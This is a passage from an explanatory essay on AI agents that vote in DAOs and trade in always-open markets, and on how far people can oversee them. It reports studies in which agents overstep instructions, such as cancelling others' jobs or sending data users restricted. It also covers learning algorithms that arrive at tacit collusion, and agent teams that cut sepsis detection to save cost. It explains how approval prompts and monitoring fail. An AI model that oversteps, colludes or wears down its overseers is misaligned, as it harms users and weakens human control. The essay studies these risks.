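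Fulay and colleagues worry that people who rely on AI representatives will gradually lose the understanding they need to supervise them. They also give the best reply, which is that most small investors have almost no influence to lose. A representative that told the teacher about one surprising vote a year would engage her more than her pension fund does now. The danger is greater with the few people who already read and debate proposals, because everyone else benefits from their work. A DAO could reasonably see it as a bad sign if turnout rose to 90% while the number of people commenting on proposals fell by half.

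### Losing to an AI voter

A member who loses a vote to human opponents could have tried to persuade them. If the opponents have left the vote to their AI stewards, she may have no one to persuade. She could address the stewards, but text that reliably changes a model's vote may work by manipulating the model, and the members with the best arguments won't necessarily be the best at manipulation.

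Forbidding personal stewards for this reason would be unfair, since human members may also ignore every argument and vote out of habit. A steward with its user's 200 tokens has no more power than the user. But an AI delegate with 42% of the delegated votes is in a position closer to an official's and should have to meet a higher standard. Its operator could publish the delegate's instructions in advance, give members time to object before it votes, and name a person who can withdraw a vote based on a factual mistake. A DAO could also cap the share of votes that any delegate, human or AI, may cast.

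*Toward Web 4.0* proposes a similar limit on the voting power of AI agents and notes that no current DAO enforces one. To enforce one, a DAO would have to tell AI voters from human ones and stop people from splitting their tokens among several accounts. No existing technical standard guarantees this. A cap on delegates is easier to apply because members assign tokens to them openly, but it wouldn't catch ten delegates with different names that run on the same model.

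### Who controls the model

The personal steward is meant to take power away from large delegates. Divya Siddarth makes a broader version of this argument in the talk *AI + Democracy*, which proposes personal agents as part of democratic infrastructure, to constrain AI's power before it concentrates beyond public control. But a personal agent can weaken that concentration only if its user controls it in practice.

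Suppose a DAO has 1,000 members with one token each, of whom 63 normally vote. The other 937 adopt stewards that run on the same model. One night the developer updates the model, and 8% of the stewards switch from no to yes on a proposal. That moves 75 votes, more than the 63 members who normally vote could cast. The developer may not have intended this or even know that the DAO exists. No member has changed her mind, and each user sees at most one odd vote, which she could easily put down to chance.

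*Toward Web 4.0* warns that results could come to reflect the preferences of a few model operators. Members could reduce the risk by using models from different companies, although models trained on much the same text may share some biases. Each steward could also vote again on 50 old proposals after every update and ask its user about any answer that changed. This would catch many accidental shifts, but not a developer who intervened in one particular vote.

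### A director in Kazakhstan and a minister in Albania

Two governments have given AI systems titles that suggest real authority. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as an independent voting member. The fund owns stakes in the country's oil, uranium and railway companies. It said it had trained SKAI on its internal documents, including past board decisions.

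Even if SKAI's vote counts, its formal power is limited, because one vote on a board of nine decides a question only when the other eight are evenly split. It was unclear whether the vote did count, because Kazakhstan's general company law reserved board seats for humans. SKAI's independence is also doubtful. An independent director should be able to challenge the managers, but SKAI's training material comes from the organisation it is meant to scrutinise. A system trained on old board decisions may be good at detecting departures from past practice but bad at detecting that the practice itself was wrong.

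Kazakh citizens ultimately own the fund, but they don't elect its human directors either. The board's legitimacy comes from the government that appoints it, and adding SKAI neither creates nor removes that authority. Danaher's objection would apply more strongly if the other directors began to defer to SKAI's vote. The fund could show whether this is happening by publishing how often SKAI disagrees with the majority and how often a director changes position afterwards.

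In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would make public tenders free of corruption. Until then, Diella had been a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. Rama said that decisions on tenders would pass to it step by step, so it received the title before the power to make those decisions. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, which left the legal authority with a human politician.

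If Diella did choose the winners of tenders, Danaher's argument would apply directly. Taxpayers can't opt out as DAO members can, and a construction firm that loses a contract needs reasons it can challenge. Reuters reported at the time that the government had not explained what human oversight there would be or how it would prevent manipulation. An AI has no relatives to favour, which is an advantage in a country with a history of corrupt tenders. But an official who wanted to favour a particular firm could change Diella's instructions or write the tender so that only that firm qualified.

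The government could get much of the benefit with less opacity if Diella checked the documents and a published formula scored the bids, say 60% for price, 30% for quality and 10% for speed. A firm that lost by two points could then see where it lost them and appeal to a person with the power to reverse the award.

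## What changes when the system never stops?

A fund manager who buys the wrong shares at 3:50 in the afternoon is partly protected by the market's schedule. The market closes ten minutes later, the firm checks the day's trades overnight, and a colleague may spot the mistake before it grows. Similarly, if a DAO keeps a proposal open for five days, a member who was travelling on Monday can still object on Thursday. But if most members' AI agents vote in the first minute, the objection comes too late unless the agents reconsider their votes.

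Cryptocurrency markets have never closed, and American stock exchanges are extending their hours. The main exchanges were due to start trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). That cuts the weeknight break from eight hours to one, though the exchanges still close for weekends and holidays. Overnight trading through brokerages and banks is still small, at 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021.

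With so few buyers and sellers overnight, a single order can move the price a long way. During the day, the exchange that lists a share must pause trading if the price stays at its limit for 15 seconds. The night rules, in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), have no automatic pause and instead require trading venues to keep prices within about 20% of where they stood that evening. For shares that closed at $1 or more, the limit is never tighter than $3 either way, so a $5 share could fall to $2 before reaching the limit. The listing exchange can halt trading in a share for the rest of the night, but someone there has to decide to do it.

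### The arithmetic of delay

The cost of a fault depends on how fast it loses money and how long it runs:

$$\text{loss}=r\times(t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{stop}})$$

Here *r* is the rate of loss, and the two times are how long people take to notice the fault and then to stop it.

On 1 August 2012, a faulty trading system cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out certain orders. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned that function on. The old function needed a counter to tell it when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. The eighth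 server therefore kept trading after orders were complete, turning 212 small customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes.

Knight could have shortened both delays. Its systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the system that placed the orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would have triggered almost at once.

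The software followed fixed rules that engineers could read line by line, and they still took 45 minutes to stop it. A firm whose AI agent goes wrong may never find out why, so it shouldn't wait for a diagnosis before stopping the agent.

### Eight hours with nobody watching

Most faults in a customer's account will be much slower. Suppose a client has $1,700 in an agentic account, about the average at Robinhood, and the agent misreads her instruction. Every ten minutes it buys and sells $1,000 of a thinly traded cryptocurrency, losing $5 in costs each time. At $30 an hour, she loses $240, or 14% of the account, during eight hours of sleep. A cap that stopped the agent after a $30 loss would have ended the trading within the first hour.

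Slow faults can cost more than sudden ones because people take longer to notice them. An AI agent that put a client's $20,000 into a fund charging an unnecessary $160 a year would cost her 44 cents a day, and she might not notice for ten years. If the agent did the same for 100,000 clients, they would lose $16 million a year in total.

A fault can also build up without any single trade looking wrong. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece from the professional body for investment managers, describes a hypothetical agent that rebalances a portfolio at 3:07 a.m. In another of its scenarios, a portfolio gradually becomes too dependent on one risk although no trade breaches a limit. For example, an agent forbidden to put more than 5% of a portfolio into any one company could buy 4% stakes in twelve companies that all depend on the construction of data centres.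 If construction slowed, 48% of the portfolio would fall together. Someone who checked the trades one at a time would approve them all, but a weekly review of the whole portfolio would probably reveal the problem.

A firm can widen the agent's limits because the agent keeps running into them, and then never tighten them again. The same piece gives the example of Two Sigma, an investment firm that settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025. One of its researchers had changed live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years. A person made those changes, not an AI agent, but the case shows how long a firm can take to notice that its software no longer does what the firm approved.

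### When thousands of agents make the same move

Some of the harm isn't visible in any single client's account. Suppose 10,000 clients have agents that run on the same model, and a headline at 2 a.m. leads all the agents to sell the same share. Each client wakes up to find that their agent made a reasonable sale at a disappointing price. None of them can see that the agents' combined selling caused much of the price drop.

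This is an example of herding, in which many decision-makers make the same move at once because they share data, models or signals. Investors normally get some protection from each other's independence, since one person's mistaken sale meets another's mistaken purchase. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula helps to explain how this can happen. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

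$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones if the correlation between them is about 0.68. At that correlation, a thousand forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.5.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a small experiment that shows how a shared signal can do this. Groups of nine agents chose between two resources, A and B, and a group could finish eight jobs if at least six of its requests went to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, none of the 24 groups running one of the models finished all eight jobs. Seventeen sent every request to A, and the other seven sent almost none there. The researchers then redistributed the same numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one. The total number of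 requests to A hardly changed, but nine groups now finished all eight jobs, a difference that studying the agents one at a time would not have revealed.

Ren and colleagues report that in Federal Reserve experiments, language models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. Lee (2026) concludes from this work that AI traders could reduce the risk herding poses to financial stability. But herding in those experiments means ignoring your own information to follow other people's trades. Agents that share a model and a news feed can make the same trades without following each other, because they all have the same information.

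Trading alike can also help a market. In a simulated market with one asset, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The models had accurate information, so trading alike corrected prices faster. But *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes simulated traders that read the same misleading commentary and mispriced the asset together, with the more capable models acting more alike. Better models could therefore make markets calmer most of the time but make the rare bad days worse.

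There is much less evidence from real markets. CFA Institute (2026) cites a 2025 study by Aghbabali, Chung and Huh, which found that investors increasingly traded in the same direction after ChatGPT's release. Plenty else changed in markets over those years, so the timing alone doesn't show that AI was the cause. The standard measure of herding compares how lopsided a group's trades are with how lopsided they would be if everyone decided independently. None of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed had applied such a measure to live trading by AI agents.

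Agents at retail brokers probably control too little money to disrupt daytime trading in a large company's shares. The $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts could have more effect at night, or in a small cryptocurrency. According to Future Nexus, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden has warned that agents responding alike to similar prompts could amplify volatility, and the Bank is running herding simulations with other institutions. The same article describes a recent sell-off that happened without AI agents, because people who had read the same essay had made the same bets.

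### Learning not to compete

Trading algorithms can also harm other investors by competing too little. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every thousand shares either of them buys raises the price by $1. The more they buy, the less profit is left on each share.

| What the two traders do | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete (3,333 shares each) | $11,111 | $11,111 |
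| Both hold back (2,500 shares each) | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| First buys 3,750, second holds back | $14,063 | $9,375 |

Two traders can both earn more if they hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. Human traders would normally need some understanding with each other to resist, and regulators look for evidence of that understanding in messages and phone calls.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, showed that algorithms can learn to trade less aggressively without communicating or being told to cooperate. They simulated a market 1,000 times with two algorithmic traders that were given the asset's value. Each used a simple learning algorithm that tries different order sizes, records the profit from each, and gradually settles on the most profitable. When there was little random trading by others, their profits were about 10% above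 the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the way to what a perfect cartel would earn.

In these quiet markets, the algorithms learned something like a threat. If the price jumped further than expected, as it would if one of them cheated, both traded aggressively for a couple of rounds, which cut everybody's profits, and then held back again. When the researchers stopped the algorithms from seeing past prices, the extra profit disappeared.

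In noisy markets, the algorithms traded cautiously because they had learned badly. When a large order coincides with an unlucky price swing, it loses a lot of money, so the algorithm gives it a low score and stops trying it. The score is then never corrected, even though the order was a good idea. If an order gets lucky, the algorithm keeps using it until the score is accurate. Over time both algorithms drop their most aggressive strategies, and both make more money because neither competes hard. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it would be hard to prosecute.

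Other investors pay for those profits, and prices become less informative. In a follow-up that Goldstein (2026) presented at a European Central Bank forum, algorithms that could plan ahead learned to push prices up together and then sell, creating bubbles and sudden falls.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and here there is no agreement. This is a fair point that matters a great deal in court, but it matters less to a saver who gets a worse price. Goldstein draws the more useful conclusion that rules built to detect communication or intent may miss this behaviour entirely.

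The simulations differ greatly from a brokerage app. The algorithms were identical to one another and much simpler than language models, and they needed at least 20 million rounds before their behavior stabilized. An algorithm making one trade a second would need about three and a half years of ordinary trading days to complete that many rounds, but less than eight months in a market that never closes. A firm could do the same training much faster in a simulator. The agents that retail customers use mostly don't learn from their own trades in this way, so the finding applies first to professional trading firms.

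### An agent each, or one for everyone

Agents can also get in each other's way even when nobody gains from it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five recent models in settings where several people shared something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. In some runs, a single coordinator agent served everybody. In others, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message each other.

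Separate agents produced worse results for the group than a coordinator did in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget overnight, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator. With Sonnet 5, teams achieved 12% and a coordinator achieved 32%. Larger teams often did less. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without asking.

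The group orders and bookings show most clearly how speed can cause failures. One person in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen the message when it ordered only 47% to 67% of the time. It had often gone ahead without waiting for its messages. The researchers then took failed runs and blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With this change, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply run again.

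None of these settings involved trading or voting, where the closest equivalent is probably a DAO whose members' stewards all want to spend the same treasury. A single coordinator might spend it better, but it would hold the kind of concentrated power that personal stewards are meant to prevent, and it couldn't be fully loyal to two members who wanted the same $50,000. Separate agents don't have to do worse than a coordinator. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

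### Why anyone would want a system that never stops

Delay is also the best argument for constant operation. A sleeping client may take eight hours to notice a fault in her agent, but without an agent she would take just as long to notice a market crash.

Suppose she has borrowed $6,000 against $10,000 of cryptocurrency. The lender's software sells her holdings and charges a 10% penalty if the loan exceeds 75% of their value. At 3 a.m. the value of her cryptocurrency drops to $8,000, which puts the loan right at the limit. An agent could repay $1,000 from her savings, bringing the loan down to a safer 62.5%. If nobody acts and the price drops any further, she could wake up to a $600 penalty.

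Large investors already rely on software for much of this work. BlackRock's Aladdin platform runs risk analysis and rebalancing on more than $21 trillion of assets, according to the CFA Institute piece on AI trading. Software doesn't get tired at 4 a.m., and it can check every holding each minute, while a person might check a few a day. Agents' immunity to panic is less certain. The Federal Reserve experiments are encouraging, but Ren and colleagues also describe simulated markets in which agents' optimism spread until it produced a bubble.

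Speed is even more valuable during an attack. If a thief is draining a DAO's funds at $1 million a minute, an agent that freezes them after two minutes saves $38 million compared with an engineer who takes forty minutes to wake up and log in.

The case for letting an agent watch an account all night is much stronger than the case for letting it trade all night. Someone saving for retirement in 20 years gains almost nothing from buying shares at 2 a.m., when few people are trading and prices are worse. A sensible default would let the agent monitor the account at all hours and take a few protective steps, such as repaying a loan, but wait until the client is awake to make new investments.

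### Waiting on purpose

Code on a blockchain can carry out a decision the second a vote ends, so many DAOs add a waiting period, or timelock, between the vote and the action. Two days is common. During that time, members can read the code that is about to run, take out their money if they don't like it, or ask whoever can cancel the action to do so.

In April 2022, an attacker exploited the lack of a waiting period between votes and payments at the cryptocurrency project Beanstalk. The attacker borrowed a huge sum for a few seconds, used it to get a two-thirds majority of the votes, approved a proposal that handed over the project's reserves, and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $180 million. The proposal had been public for a day, but nobody had time to react once the votes appeared. A two-day wait after the vote would have given members a chance to stop the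 payment or get their money out.

The same wait is expensive in an emergency. In September 2021, a faulty update at the lending project Compound caused it to give out far too many reward tokens. Compound's rules required about a week of review, voting and waiting before any correction could take effect, and tokens worth tens of millions of dollars went to the wrong people. If a flaw loses $100,000 an hour, a two-day wait increases the loss by $4.8 million.

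A DAO can avoid much of this problem by letting a small group of members, or an AI agent, freeze payments immediately, while still requiring the full wait before anyone moves money or changes the rules. A false alarm would then usually cause a few hours of inconvenience. It could do more harm if borrowers were trying to repay loans while prices fell, and someone might deliberately trick the agent into a freeze for that reason. The freeze should therefore end automatically after a day or so unless members vote to extend it.

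A waiting period helps only if somebody uses it. A two-day wait that starts on a Friday evening may pass without anyone reading the code, especially in a DAO whose members have left everything to their stewards. During the wait, the stewards could send their users a plain description of any large payment and the date it becomes irreversible.

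## Can a person meaningfully oversee a system that acts all day and night?

Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor what a system does and correct, stop or reverse it. Waiting periods, approval prompts and stop buttons are examples, and they all depend on somebody using them. Oversight is nominal if the person responsible can't affect the results in practice, for example because she gets 400 requests a day and approves them all.

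Suppose Leila puts $5,000 into a separate account at her broker. She tells an AI agent to hold a balanced mix of shares and bonds and to cut back if markets get rough, then turns off the approval step and goes to bed. At 2 a.m. the agent reads a headline and sells $2,000 of her shares. Whether anyone controlled that sale depends on what control requires.

### Tracking reasons and tracing actions

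In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. They were thinking mainly of autonomous weapons but also applied the idea to self-driving cars.

Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to act differently if those reasons or the facts were different. One of their examples is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, but did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, an agent that sells whenever a headline contains the word "crash" would sell after a train crash as well as a market crash. Leila's broker could test for this by changing the headline and rerunning the decision. The agent also has to respond to Leila's own circumstances. If she lost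 her job last week, she probably wants to take less risk, but the agent can't adjust for that without the information.

Their *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can fairly hold them to account for it. This person doesn't have to be present when the system acts. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink beforehand, and Leila's control over a 2 a.m. sale could likewise come from what she understood and decided the previous afternoon. The condition fails if the developer knows that the model misreads headlines but assumes customers are supervising it, while Leila accepts responsibility but thinks the model reads headlines perfectly.

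People can also gain control by simplifying the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that deals badly with cyclists may still be under meaningful control on roads with separate cycle lanes. Leila could similarly restrict the agent to a few large funds and normal trading hours, so that it would face fewer situations it could misjudge.

### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the person who does the overseeing. They argue that this person can reduce risk effectively only if she meets four conditions, which Leila mostly doesn't meet at 2 a.m.:

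| Condition | What it means | Leila at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | She could disconnect the agent, but that wouldn't undo the sale |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Her phone shows the sale but not what caused it |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | She is asleep |
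| Fitting intentions | She wants to do the job properly | She does, since the money is hers |

A broker's employee might be awake and well informed but have the wrong intentions for overseeing trading agents, because the broker earns more when the agents trade more. Sterz and colleagues also warn about pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone oversight experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash.

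Leila therefore isn't overseeing the sale while it happens. But Sterz and colleagues also count reversing bad decisions and adjusting the system as oversight. So she could oversee the agent reasonably well over a month if she reads its log each morning and tightens its limits when something looks wrong. Daily checks are enough for $5,000 in ordinary shares, but they would be far too slow for an agent that could lose all her savings in one night.

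### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns similar ideas into law for systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret and override their output, and halt them with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should check or reject it.

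In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance leaves out systems that judge whether a product suits a customer, and those used solely to lend money against a customer's existing investments. The guidance gives no example of a trading agent. So a model that refuses Ana a car loan is covered, but the agent that sold Leila's shares probably isn't. The list doesn't mention shareholder votes either. Separate EU market rules already require investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

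Article 14 doesn't yet apply even to lenders. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for these uses, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on developers without adequately addressing how design and context cause automation bias. A developer can supply a clear screen and a prominent warning, but these won't help much if a lender expects each employee to process 60 applications an hour.

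### Why watching a machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, and then ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person struggles to concentrate for more than about half an hour on a screen where almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skills they don't practise, yet they have to step in when conditions are unusual and the job demands the most skill.

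A better machine can make oversight worse because it gives the operator less practice. If Leila's agent manages her account well for five years, she may know less about investing when she needs to overrule it than she did when she opened the account.

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He thinks such policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, even if the official nearly always agrees with the algorithm. The official may then take the blame for the algorithm's errors.

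Green wants the institution to show that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before it uses either, and to let the public examine the evidence. A fund manager could test its oversight of share votes by slipping 100 recommendations that plainly break its voting policy into the reviewers' queue and publishing how many they catch. If they catch only 30, the manager would have little basis for citing their review as a safeguard.

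### What people approve

Recent experiments have measured how well people catch an agent's mistakes. In one by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. For example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies individual invoices into a file and then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. The researchers gave each group of 20 people a different kind of prompt:

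| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

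The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, but the overall improvement is large. A broker could take the same approach by replacing "Buy $200 of X?" with "This order would put 48% of your account into companies that depend on data centres. You asked for no more than 20%."

Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they may do worse in real life. A client who has approved 200 sound trades in a row has less reason to expect a bad one than someone in a test where half the requests are unsafe. But people may take more care with their own money.

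*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and allowed 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Another group had an AI reviewer that referred all seven to them for a decision, but they still allowed 46.1%, so better detection alone would not have helped them.

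A third group could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked even less overreach than the people who approved every action, by about 20 percentage points. This was mainly because 81% of their rules were "ask", which left the decision for later, and they then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. Rules that settled the matter in advance stopped 31 of 46 unwanted actions. The people who chose "never" may have been more cautious, so this doesn't prove that firm rules work better. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a client's confidence is poor evidence that her oversight works.

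### Approval fatigue

People who face too many approval prompts may stop reading them or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, since people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

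A long record of approvals is hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A broker that raises an agent's limits because the client has approved its last 100 trades may be rewarding the agent for wearing her down. Refusing requests can be frustrating too. One practitioner refused several, but the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

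*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that commercial agents rely heavily on users' approval, and that the only alternative is often an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over. Leila would then have to either answer every request or trust a second opaque model.

The effort needed to correct a mistake also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. Sterz and colleagues similarly warn that people may avoid overriding a system if they must write a report each time. A portfolio manager who can accept a voting recommendation with one click but must write a page to reject it will probably reject too few.

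Automation bias isn't inevitable, though. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that nine studies showed evidence of it and four didn't. It was weaker or absent when experts did realistic tasks from their own field, while many of the studies that found it used online workers with little reason to be careful. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their judgement in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure didn't make such errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe.

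These results suggest that a portfolio manager could oversee share votes much better than a typical client oversees trades. But retail brokers rely on clients for oversight.

### When agents check one another

A firm might try to save human attention by having several agents check each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents protect people as well as one agent does. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

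The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases to save money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases they caught was 59 percentage points lower than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from tests of the team on another task.

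The researchers think the main cause on the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients, or fix the problem when they noticed it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task.

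Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. All the models came from Anthropic, and none of the tasks involved trading. Still, many trading systems also divide the work, with one agent reading the news, another choosing trades and a third checking risk. A firm could give one agent authority to refuse any order that is bad for the portfolio as a whole, and have a person check a sample of that agent's decisions.

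People can also leave problems for each other to catch. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reports that, according to the company's launch disclosures, Robinhood doesn't supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents that customers connect. If a customer assumes that the broker is watching for strange trades, there may be nobody watching.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

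Oversight can happen before each action, while the system is running, or before it starts. Approving each action gives the client the most say over individual trades, and Robinhood uses this method by default for the agents inside its app. But it takes the most attention, and it would prevent Leila's agent from acting while she sleeps.

A client who supervises an agent lets it act but watches it and can intervene. The outside agents that Robinhood began admitting in May work this way. The customer gets a notification for every trade and can disconnect an agent with one tap. This helps when a fault repeats, because she can disconnect the agent after the second bad trade. It can't prevent the first one, and losses grow until she looks at her phone.

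Limits set in advance keep working when nobody is paying attention. Robinhood's separate accounts are one example, and so is the monthly spending limit that customers must set before an agent can use their credit card, according to The Deep Dive's *Robinhood Markets Gives AI Agents Authority to Execute Trades, Make Purchases* (2026). These designs also avoid the main weakness of the rules in Yan's experiment, because Leila can't answer "ask me later" when she decides how much to deposit. She has to choose a limit to open the account.

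A limit also leaves fewer approvals to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its coding agent made 84% fewer requests for approval when it could act freely inside a closed-off part of the computer. With the same reduction, a client who gets 50 requests a day would get eight and might read each one.

Limits depend on the judgment of the person who sets them, and an agent can stay within them and still trade badly. The best arrangement for most clients is probably a firm limit enforced by the broker, approval for a few important actions, and a regular check of the rest.

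### How much one person can check

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each decision can check 160 in an eight-hour day without a break:

$$\frac{8\times 60}{3}=160$$

Three minutes is not long to read a company's news and compare a trade with the client's instructions, but participants in these experiments spent far less. If the agent in each of Robinhood's roughly 150,000 agentic accounts made one trade a day, the firm would need about 940 reviewers to give every trade three minutes. Keeping even one reviewer on duty around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, because a week has 168 hours.

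Human review is more feasible for share votes. If a fund manager has 15,000 votes a year, one person could check them all in 94 working days. Many American companies hold their annual meetings in the spring, so the manager would need several reviewers then. A firm that manages trillions of dollars can afford them, so if its oversight is only nominal, that is largely by choice.

When there are too many decisions to check, a firm can check a random sample. Suppose a fault affects 1% of an agent's decisions. The chance that a random decision is free of the fault is 0.99, so the chance that *n* random decisions are all free of it is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty decision, the firm needs

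$$1-0.99^n\ge 0.95\quad\text{so}\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

which means 299 checks. At three minutes each, they take about 15 hours, or nearly two working days. That is cheap for a broker with 150,000 agents, provided that it checks decisions from agents that run on the same model. A client can't do the same, because an agent that makes ten trades a day needs a month to produce 299 of them.

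The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault whenever it comes up. If reviewers miss 55% of faulty decisions, as people with the ordinary prompt did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the firm needs 665 checks. To find a fault that affects one decision in 1,000, even a perfect reviewer needs 2,995 checks, which take almost 19 working days. Random checks are good at finding common faults but bad at finding rare disasters, so a broker should check every very large order before it goes through and sample the rest.

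### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

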